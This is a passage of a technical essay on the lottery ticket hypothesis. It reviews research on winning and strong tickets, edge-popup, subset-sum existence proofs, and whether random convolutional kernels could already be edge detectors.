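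The same group had already found a way around the problem in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis at Scale* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019). They changed step 4 of the procedure, resetting the surviving weights to their values from slightly after the start of training. For the 20-layer ResNet they chose step 500 of 30,000, after the network had seen each training image once or twice. The subnetworks then did better than the full network. The change also worked for VGG-19, and for ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 79% of its weights removed. With 89% removed, ResNet-50 lost only one percentage point of accuracy.

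These subnetworks don't start from random weights, so Frankle and colleagues later called them "matching" subnetworks instead of winning tickets. They are still much better than randomly pruned ones. In ResNet-20, random pruning did no harm as long as more than 80% of the weights remained, while pruning with an early reset did no harm down to 13.4%. In VGG-16, the corresponding limits were 16.8% and 1.2%.

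### Stability to training noise

To explain why a few hundred steps make such a difference, Frankle and colleagues measured how much the outcome of training depends on chance. Even from identical starting weights, two training runs differ, because SGD takes the examples in a random order and the program often crops or flips the images at random. The researchers call this SGD noise. Their test trains a network for *k* steps, makes two copies, and finishes training each copy with different noise, giving final weights W₁ and W₂. It then measures the error of the blended networks

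αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂

for 30 values of α between 0 and 1. The instability is the highest error along this line minus the average error of the two copies. Below two percentage points, they count the network as stable.

Blending the weights of two good networks can easily produce a bad one. The hand-built XOR solution has hidden units with weights (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). Suppose a second run finds the same solution with the two units in the opposite order. Halfway between the two runs, both units have weights (0, 0), and the network gives the same answer to every input. But if all the blends work, the two copies have ended up in the same low-loss region, often called a basin.

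Only LeNet was stable from its random start. In the other networks, the worst blends did no better than guessing. These networks all became stable during training, ResNet-20 after 3% of it and ResNet-50 after 20%. Their heavily pruned subnetworks became stable sooner, after 0.8% of training for ResNet-20 and 5.5% for ResNet-50, and began to match the full network's accuracy at about the same point. When warmup or smaller steps produced winning tickets at initialization, those tickets were also stable from the start.

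This limits what winning tickets can show about the stock claim. In the larger networks, under standard settings, the random initial weights do not yet determine which basin training will reach, and magnitude pruning finds no special subnetwork among them. Good tickets could still exist there, since magnitude pruning is only one search method and there are too many masks to try them all. But the good starting points found in these networks were partly a product of training.

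### Several tickets from one start

If a ticket won because of its lucky starting weights, we might expect repeated searches from the same start to find those weights again. Grosse and Backes tested this in *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?* For each of three networks (two small convolutional networks and a small ResNet), they drew five sets of starting weights and ran the whole pruning procedure five times from each set, with different SGD noise each time.

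The five masks from the same start overlapped about as much as random masks would, even at the first pruning step, where each keeps half of the weights. At that step, a weight in one random mask has a (½)⁴, or about 6%, chance of being in the other four. In the network trained on pictures of clothing, the measured share was around 7% in most layers and 10% in the first. After three pruning steps, almost no weight was in all five masks. The tickets' outputs also differed, so they were not the same network with its units in a different order.

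The networks were small and trained for only 15 passes through the data, and some of the masks were so sparse that accuracy had already dropped. Still, the result fits the stability test well. When noise determines which basin a network reaches, it also determines which weights end up large and therefore survive pruning. When Grosse and Backes removed some of the randomness from training, the masks overlapped more than expected by chance.

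The finding only partly supports the golden ticket view. It fits the prediction that a random network contains many usable subnetworks. But if almost any weight can belong to a winning ticket, depending on the order of the training examples, then the starting values do little to determine which subnetworks win.

### Relearning the pruned solution

Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, give a different account of why tickets learn well. They first found that tickets do not have unusually strong gradients, which would speed up learning. They then compared each trained ticket with the pruned solution, which is the trained and pruned network from which its mask was taken, before the weights were reset.

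They used LeNet-5 on MNIST, keeping 5% of its weights and resetting them to their random starting values, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, keeping 20% and resetting them to their values at training step 2,000. For each, they trained five copies of the ticket and five networks with the same mask but ordinary random starting weights. In the table, distance is the straight-line distance between two networks' weights, and disagreement is the share of test images they classify differently.

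| | LeNet-5, ticket | LeNet-5, random start | ResNet-50, ticket | ResNet-50, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.5% | 97.2% | 75.7% | 71.2% |
| Distance from the pruned solution before training | 13.6 | 17.5 | 147 | 200 |
| Distance from the pruned solution after training | 8.0 | 25.6 | 39 | 216 |
| Disagreement with the pruned solution | 0.9% | 2.8% | 9.4% | 20.3% |

The tickets started closer to the pruned solution and moved towards it, while the other networks moved away. Averaging the weights of a trained ticket and the pruned solution in any proportion gave a network that worked, so the two shared a basin. Resetting the weights hardly mattered on MNIST. When Evci and colleagues skipped that step and continued training the pruned solution, the resulting network's predictions differed from that solution's on 0.8% of the images, almost the same as for the tickets.

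This weakens the view that a ticket is a lucky start, in which the random weights happened to suit the task and pruning revealed them. The full network had already found a solution from those weights, and pruning chose the mask to fit that solution, so the ticket begins near it and learns it again. The control with new random weights shows that the starting weights matter, but they matter because they lead back to that solution. The control does not test whether they were better than other random weights before the mask existed.

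Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, tried to reuse a mask with a new random start. A unit that detects one pattern in the first network may detect another in the second, so the old mask can cut the wrong connections. To correct for this, they trained a second full network from the new start, paired up units that responded to the same images, and rearranged the mask to match. Subnetworks with the rearranged mask were consistently more accurate than those with the original one, especially after heavy pruning. So at least part of the accuracy lost with new random weights comes from a mismatch between weights and mask, and the original weights need not be exceptional. Like the original tickets, though, the method works poorly unless the weights come from slightly after the start of training.

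A ticket may need to keep only fairly coarse information from its starting weights. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which restoring the signs of the weights affected performance more than restoring their sizes. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) found that tickets in toy networks start near the weight patterns that encode each feature after training, which gives some support to the stock claim. However, retraining often put the same kind of pattern in a different hidden unit, so the ticket preserved a family of possible solutions more than a particular set of units.

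Evci and colleagues' results show that tickets with the same mask and starting weights make a poor ensemble. Five trained ResNet-50 tickets of this kind made such similar mistakes that averaging their outputs raised accuracy by only about half a percentage point. Averaging five networks with the same mask but random starting weights raised it by 2.9 points, and averaging five separately trained and pruned networks raised it by 2.2. Tickets from different runs might do better, since their masks differ.

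### Language models and the hypothesis today

A direct test on a large language model would be extremely expensive, because iterative pruning requires training the model a dozen times or more. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) notes that researchers have found trainable subnetworks in transformers by resetting the weights to their values from early in training. Recent experiments on larger language models address related questions but start from trained weights.

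Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 200 billion tokens, removed half of its parameters by several methods, and trained each pruned network on 50 billion more. They compared each result with a network of the same shape that started from random weights. The table gives average accuracy on eight tests for three of the pruning methods.

| What the method removes | Pruned model | Random start, 50 billion tokens | Random start, 250 billion tokens |
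|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 64.4% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| Channels (Minitron) | 66.3% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Individual weights (Wanda) | 68.1% | 61.6% | 67.2% |

With 50 billion tokens each, the pruned models always outperformed the randomly initialized ones. When the randomly initialized models were trained on as much data as the whole pruning process had used, they matched or overtook most of the models that had lost whole layers or channels. Models pruned weight by weight mostly kept a small advantage. The surviving weights here kept their trained values, so their advantage reflects what Xu and colleagues' model had learned from 200 billion tokens and isn't evidence about luck at initialization.

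In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a random 1% of the weights of a small Qwen2.5 model on tasks whose answers a program can check. Nearly all of the 20 subsets they tried did as well as training every weight, although the subsets overlapped no more than expected by chance. Performance held up down to about 0.05% of the weights and collapsed below 0.01%. But the other 99% of the weights stayed in the model with their values from earlier training, so these subsets were not subnetworks learning on their own. If almost any random subset works, the idea of a special "winning ticket" doesn't explain much. Adewuyi and colleagues conclude that the number of trainable weights matters much more than which ones they are.

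Finding tickets has not become a practical way to save computation, as *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) describes a faster search that took 8 minutes to find a subnetwork of ResNet-20 with 0.7% of the weights, compared with 95 minutes for iterative pruning. Its subnetwork was also more accurate, at 74% compared with 68%, but both figures are far below the full network's accuracy, and the new method had a clear advantage only for subnetworks this small.

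Frankle's 2023 doctoral thesis, also called *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, narrows the original claim. It finds trainable subnetworks at initialization only "in small-scale settings" and otherwise within the first 5% of training. Frankle also examined methods that try to prune a network at initialization and found that the only useful information they extract is how many weights to keep in each layer, not which ones.

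In a May 2026 interview, *Embracing empiricism* (Scallan, 2026), Frankle still thought there was "something special about the random values" but called the work only a small insight into how networks might learn. Frankle knew of no replacement for the original search method. Frankle also said "It was an interesting paper for 2018, but it's 2026 now," and now advises people who write papers on the problem to find a more relevant one.

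### Does ordinary training use the tickets?

Subnetworks that train well on their own clearly exist. In small networks they can be trained from the random initialization, and in larger ones from a point early in training. The lottery ticket conjecture also requires the full network to learn by training such a subnetwork. Frankle and colleagues trained a subnetwork by itself and as part of the full network, using the same examples in the same order, and measured how far apart its weights ended up.

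After a reset to the random start, the weights of the 20-layer ResNet's subnetwork changed in a direction at right angles to their change in the full network, so the two runs were no more alike than unrelated directions would be. After a reset to step 500, the two runs' final weights were much closer together, and accuracy rose at the same reset point. A successful subnetwork thus follows a path similar to the one it took in the full network, as the conjecture would predict.

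But the other weights may have been necessary. In the larger networks, they took part in the early steps that turned the random start into a good one. Later they may have helped steer the surviving weights towards the solution that the mask preserves. A stronger test would be to put a known ticket inside a larger network and see whether the whole network succeeds. Martinelli and colleagues found that small networks containing a winning candidate could still fail after gaining extra units, which suggests that a ticket does not guarantee success.

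## Subnetworks that work without any training

A strong ticket is a subnetwork that performs well with its random weights unchanged, whereas a winning ticket still has to be trained. This makes a strong ticket useful in the stronger sense of the stock claim. Researchers have found strong tickets in several kinds of network and have proved that wide enough random networks almost always contain them. These results are the best evidence for the stock claim, but a strong ticket works only after someone has found the right mask and deleted the rest of the network.

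### Supermasks

The first strong tickets were a by-product of research on winning tickets. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Hattie Zhou and three colleagues at Uber applied a winning ticket's mask to a network that classifies MNIST digits and measured its accuracy before any retraining. An untrained network gets about 10% of the digits right, and a random mask doesn't help. With the ticket's mask, the network got nearly 40% right using the same random weights. The researchers called a mask with this effect a supermask.

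The mask came from magnitude pruning, so it carried some information from a full training run, but only one bit per weight. To find out why that was enough, Zhou's team at Uber first retrained pruned networks in which the deleted weights kept their random starting values. These networks did worse than those with the deleted weights set to zero. The team then set a deleted weight to zero only if training had moved it towards zero, and otherwise left it at its starting value. This worked as well as setting them all to zero. Magnitude pruning seems to remove mainly weights that training was already shrinking, so setting them to zero moves them in the same direction as training would. The team therefore described masking as a form of training.

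This explanation led to better masks. Keeping only weights that were large after training and still had their original sign gave 80% accuracy on MNIST and 24% on the CIFAR-10 photographs, where guessing gives 10%. When the team also replaced each random weight with a constant of the same sign, accuracy rose to 86% and 41%.

Zhou and colleagues then searched for masks directly. They gave each weight a probability of staying in the network, drew a new random mask at each step, and used gradient descent to adjust the probabilities while the weights stayed fixed. This method reached 65.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, according to *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), in which Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues set out to improve on it.

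### The edge-popup algorithm

Ramanujan and colleagues suspected that the random draws were holding the method back, since a search that draws a new mask at every step will probably never see the same subnetwork twice. Their own algorithm, edge-popup, has no such draws:

1. Give each connection a random weight *w*, which never changes, and a score *s*.
2. In each layer, keep the k% of connections with the highest scores and set the others to zero.
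3. Run a batch of examples through this subnetwork and compute ∂L/∂I, the rate at which the loss changes with each unit's total input I.
4. Update the score of every connection, including the deleted ones, by *s* ← *s* − α (∂L/∂I) Z *w*, where Z is the output of the unit at the start of the connection, I is the input of the unit at its end, and α is a small step size.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The product Z*w* is what the connection adds to the next unit's input, or would add if it were in the network. Suppose ∂L/∂I is −2, so a larger input would lower the loss, and α is 0.1. A deleted connection with Z = 0.5 and *w* = 0.3 would raise the input, so its score rises, say from 0.50 to 0.53. A kept connection with Z = 0.5 and *w* = −0.3 lowers the input, so its score falls by the same amount, say from 0.52 to 0.49. If the cut-off lies between their scores, the first connection now replaces the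 second in the subnetwork. Ramanujan and colleagues show that this swap lowers the loss on the current batch, as long as the loss is smooth enough and the rest of the subnetwork stays the same.

A tiny change in a score usually leaves the mask unchanged, so the true derivative of the loss with respect to the score is zero almost everywhere. The algorithm instead updates each score using the derivative the loss would have if the score multiplied the weight directly.

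On CIFAR-10, the subnetworks were most accurate when the algorithm kept 30% to 70% of the connections, and least accurate when it kept very few or nearly all of them. Ramanujan and colleagues point out that the number of possible subnetworks is largest when it keeps 50%.

As the researchers widened their small convolutional networks by adding channels, the untrained subnetworks came closer to the accuracy of the fully trained networks. In a wide enough version of Conv-6, a subnetwork with half of the random weights was as accurate as the whole trained network. Accuracy also rose when they widened the network but kept the number of connections in the subnetwork the same, so the gain came at least partly from having more connections to choose from, as the scale claim would predict for this kind of search.

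On ImageNet, the algorithm kept 30% of the connections. The table shows results for random weights drawn either from a bell curve or from two values, +c and −c, where c is a constant for each layer.

| Random network | Weights kept | Accuracy, bell curve | Accuracy, +c or −c |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.6 million | 61.7% | 68.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 13 million | 66.2% | 72.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 20.6 million | 68.0% | 73.3% |

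A trained ResNet-34, with 21.8 million weights, also reaches 73.3%, so the random Wide ResNet-50 contains a subnetwork that is slightly smaller than the ResNet-34 and equally accurate. Its accuracy is still well below the 78.1% that the Wide ResNet-50 reaches when all its weights are trained.

The match with ResNet-34 depended on the two-valued weights. In those networks, all the weights in a layer have the same magnitude, and only their signs are random. The useful structure must therefore come largely from which connections the mask keeps, which doesn't fit well with the idea that a few weights happened to start with good values.

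Later searches have found much smaller strong tickets. In *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026) multiply each frozen weight by a trainable gate between 0 and 1 and penalize the expected number of open gates. Because a gate can be partly open, gradient descent can adjust it without edge-popup's shortcut. They reached 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 9.5% of the weights in a random Wide ResNet-50, and they report the same accuracy for edge-popup with half of the weights. The method also worked on image transformers, though less well. A random Swin-T with half of its weights reached 80%, compared with 87% for a fully trained one.

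### Why strong tickets exist

Ramanujan and colleagues argue informally that a wide enough random network very likely contains a subnetwork that matches a good trained network. If each subnetwork has a small probability *q* of matching and there are *S* subnetworks, the probability that none matches is roughly (1 − *q*)^*S*. This approaches zero as the network widens because *S* grows extremely quickly with width. However, the argument assumes that the subnetworks are independent, although they share most of their weights, and it doesn't establish how wide the network has to be.

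Three groups proved more precise results in 2020. Their target is any fully connected network with *l* layers of at most *d* ReLU units, subject to limits on its weights and inputs. Each group showed that a wide enough random network with 2*l* layers has, with probability at least 1 − δ, a subnetwork whose output differs from the target's by at most ε on every allowed input.

The first theorem, by Malach and colleagues, uses two random layers to imitate each layer of the target. To copy a single weight, such as 0.6, we look for a hidden unit with an incoming weight close to 0.6 and an outgoing weight close to 1, and delete its other connections. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative totals, so we need a second unit, with weights close to −0.6 and −1, to handle negative inputs. The chance that a random unit has both of its weights within ε of the right values is proportional to ε², so copying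 one weight to an accuracy of 0.01 would take tens of thousands of random units. The mask keeps only two of them, so the number of weights in the finished subnetwork is within a constant factor of the target's.

In *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata reduced the requirement by building each weight from several pieces of decreasing size, much as a binary number combines halves, quarters and eighths. They drew the random weights from a distribution in which small values are common, so that all the necessary pieces would be present. For a target network with ten layers of 100 units and ε = δ = 0.01, they calculated that Malach and colleagues' bound is about 2 × 10¹⁵ hidden units per target weight and the new bound is 630. The new bound rises to 2,450 without the limit on the overall size of the weight matrices.

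Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, showed that ordinary uniform random weights are enough and reduced the width further.

| Theorem | Distribution of the random weights | Width required, up to constants and smaller factors |
|---|---|---|
| Malach and colleagues | Uniform between −1 and 1 | d⁵l²/ε² |
| Orseau and colleagues | Density proportional to 1/\|w\| | d² log(dl/ε) |
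| Pensia and colleagues | Uniform between −1 and 1 | d log(dl/min(ε, δ)) |

### Hitting a weight with subset sums

The argument of Pensia and colleagues is that random values can add up to a target even if none of them is close to it. Suppose the target weight is 0.600 and we draw these ten values between −1 and 1:

0.417, −0.862, 0.153, −0.294, 0.738, −0.571, 0.926, −0.087, 0.345, −0.718

The closest single value is 0.738, which misses by 0.138. But ten values have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, and the best of these gives

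0.417 − 0.862 + 0.153 − 0.294 + 0.926 − 0.087 + 0.345 = 0.598,

which misses by only 0.002. A subset of just three values is almost as good, since 0.153 − 0.294 + 0.738 = 0.597. The same ten values work for other targets too. For 0.200, the best subset adds up to 0.201.

Each additional value doubles the number of subsets and so roughly halves the typical error. We therefore need a number of values proportional to log(1/ε) for some subset's sum to come within ε of the target, whereas finding a single value that close takes about 1/ε draws. George Lueker proved the logarithmic result in 1998, long before anyone applied it to neural networks.

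In the random network, each of the ten values is the product of a hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights. Deleting a connection removes that product from the sum. The units in the next layer can all use the same hidden units, each with its own choice of connections, so the required width grows with *d* and not with the number of weights, *d*².

Pensia and colleagues also proved that, for networks with two layers, the width can't be much smaller. A target layer with d² weights, each specified to a precision of ε, can take roughly (1/ε)^(d²) distinguishable forms. A random network with N connections has 2ᴺ masks. For every target to have a mask, N must be at least about d² log₂(1/ε), so a two-layer network must have a width of at least about d log(1/ε).

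A test of the method used a trained MNIST network with 500 hidden units. Each of its 397,000 weights was replaced with the sum of values chosen from a set of about 21 random ones, and accuracy stayed at 97.19%. The computation took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores because each weight required a separate search.

### Attention and quantized weights

These theorems don't cover attention in transformers, which multiplies a query from one position by a key from another. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, noticed that this puts two weight matrices side by side. With inputs *x* and *y*, the result is proportional to

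xᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ y,

so only the product of the two matrices matters. Pruning one random matrix can't imitate an arbitrary target matrix, but pruning two random matrices can make their product imitate a target product, for the same subset-sum reason as before. The value and output matrices form another such pair.

For attention with H heads and inputs of width *d*, the theorem requires each random head to have a hidden width proportional to d log(Hd^(3/2)/ε), regardless of the length of the text. The construction needs no extra layers, unlike the earlier ones. In tests with a single head and synthetic data, the error fell as 0.8 e^(−0.06n), where *n* is the hidden width, so adding about 12 dimensions halved the error.

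The theorem does not cover real language models, however. It requires heads wider than the input, but a head in the small version of GPT-2 has 64 dimensions and the input has 768. The extension to whole transformers also leaves out normalization layers, which GPT-2 has. Otsuka and colleagues nevertheless applied edge-popup to random GPT-2 models and measured their loss on Wikipedia text. Multiplying the random query and key weights by about 2.8, as the theory suggests, lowered the subnetworks' loss, which approached that of trained models.

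Another extension concerns quantized weights, which can take only a limited set of values so that they use less memory. With such weights, a subset sum can hit its target exactly. Kumar and Natale proved the first exact result of this kind in *Quantization vs Pruning* (2025), but their bound on the chance of failure shrank fairly slowly. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets*, prove that the chance of failure falls exponentially as the random network gets wider. If the possible weights are a distance η apart and an error of Δ steps is acceptable, the number of random values per target weight must be proportional to

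log[(1/η + 1)/(Δ + 1)].

Setting Δ to zero gives an exact copy. Making η very small while holding the permitted error Δη at ε gives log(1/ε), the same as for ordinary weights.

Kumar and colleagues found exact subsets for a target as large as ResNet-50, with 25 million 8-bit weights, in about 33 minutes on an ordinary processor. So once we have a trained network, finding a copy of it inside random weights can take fairly little compute.

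### From existence to mechanism

The proofs start with a trained target network and choose the mask to copy it, which seriously limits what they can explain about how networks learn. Kumar and colleagues call the target "merely a proof artifact", since nobody knows it in practice. The theorems also apply to every target of a given size. A random network that contains a good image classifier therefore also contains classifiers that label almost every image wrongly, and nothing in the random weights distinguishes the good one from the rest.

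Edge-popup needs no target network, but it does need training. The random Wide ResNet-50 has 69 million weights, each with a score that the algorithm adjusted over 100 passes through the labelled images. The update for a score is the ordinary gradient for that connection's weight, multiplied by the weight itself, so edge-popup learns from much the same information as normal training. A mask that keeps 30% of 69 million connections can record about 61 million bits, or 7.6 megabytes. Anyone with the mask and the random number generator's seed could rebuild the network, so everything it has learned from the images is in the mask.

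Malach and colleagues conclude that pruning a random network is "as strong as optimizing the value of the weights". This is an impressive result about pruning, but it weakens the argument for the golden ticket view. If a mask can express almost anything that trained weights can, then finding a good mask tells us little about how much of the solution was present at the start. Edge-popup also does more than the selection claim describes, because it deletes connections in every layer, which changes the parts themselves.

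Malach and colleagues also show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find the best mask for every possible dataset. The same is true of finding the best weights, yet gradient descent often finds good ones, so this result doesn't rule out that ordinary training finds strong tickets. The theorems don't establish whether it does, because they assume an ideal pruning procedure.

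The ten random values show that a good subset can exist without training selecting it. Suppose a simplified network multiplies its input by the sum of the ten values, which starts at 0.047. If we train this network towards a target of 0.600, gradient descent changes all ten values equally, because each has the same effect on the output. It adds about 0.055 to each and reaches the target without selecting a subset, even though there was one whose sum was within 0.002 of the target from the start. In a real network the gradients differ from weight to weight, but a good subset can still exist without affecting the path that training takes.

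Orseau and colleagues suggest that an important part of what gradient descent does may be pruning the network by driving unneeded weights to zero. The experiments at Uber give this some support, since training had shrunk many of the weights that the masks removed. But the changes to the remaining weights matter too, because the best of those masks reached only 80% accuracy on MNIST with the original random weights, while ordinary training of a similar network gives about 98%.

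### The dog-detector dispute

An online debate about the lottery ticket hypothesis also centred on the difference between a circuit existing in a network and being available to gradient descent. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that today's networks contain a dog-recognizing circuit before training. He meant a circuit in the simple sense of a unit that already responds to dogs, which gradient descent could pick out and make more influential.

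Wentworth's reason was that possible functions vastly outnumber units. Nine black or white pixels can form only 2⁹ = 512 images, but there are 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, ways to divide those images into dogs and everything else. Counting only the functions that small circuits can compute gives a smaller number, but it still grows far too quickly for a network to have a unit for each. Wentworth accepted that a dog detector is more special than a random circuit, but thought exponentially many functions were just as special.

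Another participant asked about the subnetworks that perform well at initialization. Wentworth replied that the units in such a subnetwork don't respond to dogs in the full network, because they also receive signals from connections outside the subnetwork. If none of their outputs correlates with the presence of dogs, SGD won't tend to strengthen them.

In a further reply, one participant argued that the enormous number of possible circuits may not be an obstacle, because subnetworks also far outnumber units. A network only logarithmically larger than a circuit could contain it, and the theorem of Pensia and colleagues supports this. But the participant also doubted that gradient descent can always easily find a circuit that is present at the start.

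Both counts are right, but they measure different things. In the subset-sum example, seven of the ten values add up to 0.598, but the network has that weight only if we delete the other three. With all ten in place, it behaves as if its weight were 0.047. A large random network probably contains a dog detector that the right mask would reveal, even though none of its units detects dogs. One participant in the debate agreed that "contains" can mean "under pruning".

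That participant then asked why a single unit should be the standard. If some weighted sum of the units in a layer responded to dogs, gradient descent could easily find it by training the next layer. This is a fair point, and experiments with frozen networks partly test it. When Frankle, Schwab and Morcos trained only the output layer of a deep random ResNet, the network did little better than guessing on ImageNet. Its last hidden layer therefore had almost no weighted sums useful for recognizing dogs and other objects. Wentworth favoured a broader standard based on small changes to all the weights at once, which is relevant only if training keeps the weights close to their starting values.

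Wentworth made an exception for very small circuits. Edge detection is so simple that some units might plausibly do it before any training.

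## Edge and texture detectors in convolutional networks

Wentworth made an exception for edge detection, which is one of the best-documented abilities that image classifiers learn. If the selection claim is right, the detectors in a trained network should resemble parts that existed before training. We can calculate the probability of this, which depends mainly on how many weights a detector has.

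### What a convolutional kernel computes

A convolutional kernel is a small grid of weights that a network slides across an image. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. This 3×3 kernel detects vertical edges:

```
−1   0  +1
−1   0  +1
−1   0  +1
```

Suppose a 3 × 3 kernel with the weights −1, 0 and 1 in each row slides across a patch of a grey image that is dark on the left and bright on the right, where every row of pixels is 10, 10, 10, 90, 90, 90. Over the first three columns, the positive and negative products cancel and the output is 0. One column to the right, the kernel covers the values 10, 10 and 90 in each row, and the output is 3 × (90 − 10) = 240. The next position also gives 240, and the last, where every pixel is bright, gives 0. The kernel therefore responds to the boundary and gives 0 in uniform areas, whether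 dark or bright.

The grid also gives 0 for a horizontal edge, because the positive and negative amounts in each row cancel. Turning the grid on its side gives a detector for horizontal edges, and weighted sums of the two grids detect edges at the angles in between.

A colour image has three values per pixel, so a kernel in the first layer has three grids of weights, one for each colour. In deeper layers of an ordinary convolutional network, a kernel has one grid for each channel in the layer below, so a 3×3 kernel with 64 input channels has 576 weights.

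### AlexNet's kernels before and after training

AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, has 96 kernels in its first layer. Each kernel covers 11×11 pixels in three colour channels, so it has 363 weights. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton drew the starting weights from a bell curve centred on zero, so an untrained kernel looks like coloured static.

After training, most of the kernels show clear patterns. The textbook chapter *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, from Dive into Deep Learning, describes edge detectors at various angles, striped patterns that respond to particular spatial frequencies, and blobs that contrast two colours. The striped kernels can help recognize textures. When MIT CSAIL compared the 96 first-layer units of an AlexNet-type network with labelled image regions, only 13 matched a concept even loosely. Six matched textures such as "veined", six matched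 colours and one matched sky.

The kernels also depend on what the network has to learn. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) trained AlexNet to predict which group an algorithm had put each image in, instead of predicting human labels. Most of its first-layer kernels captured only colour. When the researchers filtered the images to bring out edges before training, the kernels became edge detectors.

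### Detectors in later layers

In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus visualized the features of AlexNet layer by layer. According to a summary on the website Brain Drip, the second layer responded to corners and combinations of edges, and deeper layers responded to parts of objects and whole objects.

*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah et al., 2020) sorts the units in the first five layers of a Google image classifier into groups, including detectors for edges, textures and more complex patterns. By the fifth layer, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, some units detect circles, spirals, eyes and very small heads. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes another group, which responds where fine detail on one side meets coarse detail on the other, as often happens at the boundary between an object and its background.

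The curve detectors are the best understood. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues describe ten units in one layer that each respond most to curves at a particular angle and less as the angle changes. Together the ten cover all angles, and their responses depend little on brightness, texture or colour. The network learned these detectors even though it was trained only to classify images. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the researchers worked out from the weights how the units operate, then set the weights of a new network by hand to do the same. The hand-set units responded to test curves much as the learned ones did.

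This success poses a problem for the selection claim. A curve detector combines earlier edge detectors so that each contributes at the right place and angle, which requires many weights to fit together. The researchers could reproduce this by following a design, but a random draw would have to get all the weights roughly right at once.

How much classifiers depend on texture is less certain. In an influential 2018 experiment, Geirhos and colleagues showed networks images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The networks usually classified the images by texture, while people usually classified them by shape. But Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the textures filled the background as well as the object and still contained pieces of outline.

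They instead removed one kind of information at a time. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut each image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a 6×6 grid, which destroys local shapes. People kept 76% with the finer grid. The smoothing left about half of the texture by the researchers' own measure, so the 80% may understate how much the network relies on texture. Even so, the experiment indicates that such networks rely heavily on local shape, which edge and curve detectors pick up.

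### The odds of a lucky kernel

To check whether a kernel could have come from the random stock, we need a measure of resemblance. The usual one is the cosine between a kernel *k* and a template *t*, treated as lists of *d* weights:

cos(k, t) = Σᵢ kᵢtᵢ / (|k| |t|),

where |k| is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A cosine of 1 means the same pattern at a possibly different strength, 0 means no resemblance, and −1 means the same pattern with dark and bright exchanged. Since the next layer can reverse a sign, we can ignore the sign here.

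If the weights come independently from a bell curve centred on zero, every direction in *d*-dimensional space is equally likely. The chance that a random kernel's cosine with a given template is at least *c*, in absolute value, is then

I₁₋c²((d − 1)/2, ½),

where I is the regularized incomplete beta function, which is available in most statistics software.

| Cosine of at least | 3×3, one channel (9 weights) | 7×7, one channel (49 weights) | AlexNet, 11×11×3 (363 weights) |
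|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 4,600 | 1 in 5 × 10²³ |
| 0.7 | 1 in 41 | 1 in 65 million | 1 in 10⁵⁴ |
| 0.9 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1 in 10¹³² |

A useful kernel can detect an edge at any angle, so it does not have to match one particular template. For 3×3 kernels, the weighted sums of the vertical and horizontal detectors form a plane that contains edge detectors at every angle. The chance that a random kernel has a cosine of at least *c* with some member of this plane is (1 − c²)^((d−2)/2). With c = 0.9 and d = 9, this is 0.19^3.5, or about 1 in 330. A layer with a few thousand random 3×3 kernels will therefore contain several good edge detectors, so Wentworth's exception is reasonable.

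However, a 3×3 grid is usually only part of a kernel. In an ordinary layer with 64 input channels, the network adds the outputs of 64 grids and passes on only the sum, so a grid that happens to match a template is mixed with 63 that don't. Even in a first layer with three colour channels, a 3×3 kernel has 27 weights, and the chance of a 0.9 match with a given template falls to 1 in 14 billion.

AlexNet's kernels allow many more templates, but still far too few to make a close match by chance likely. We can describe a striped edge detector by its horizontal and vertical position, angle, stripe width, phase, length and breadth, plus two numbers for its colour. If each of the nine properties can take 100 values, there are 10¹⁸ templates. The chance that any of AlexNet's 96 random kernels matches any template with a cosine of at least 0.9 is at most about 1 in 10¹¹². A typical random kernel's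 closest match among all 10¹⁸ would have a cosine below about 0.44.

The scale claim cannot explain these detectors, because no practical increase in width would make a good match likely among the network's random kernels. A reasonable chance of one good match would require about 10¹¹⁴ random kernels, and the largest networks have trillions of weights.

The masks from the previous section can improve the odds by changing the kernels. Suppose the template's weights are all equally large, and a mask keeps only the random weights whose signs match the template's. With hundreds of weights, the cosine between the masked kernel and the template is then almost always close to 1/√π, or 0.56. An unmasked kernel would have a chance of much less than 1 in 10²³ of matching the template that well. But the mask builds the detector by deleting about half of the weights to suit the template.

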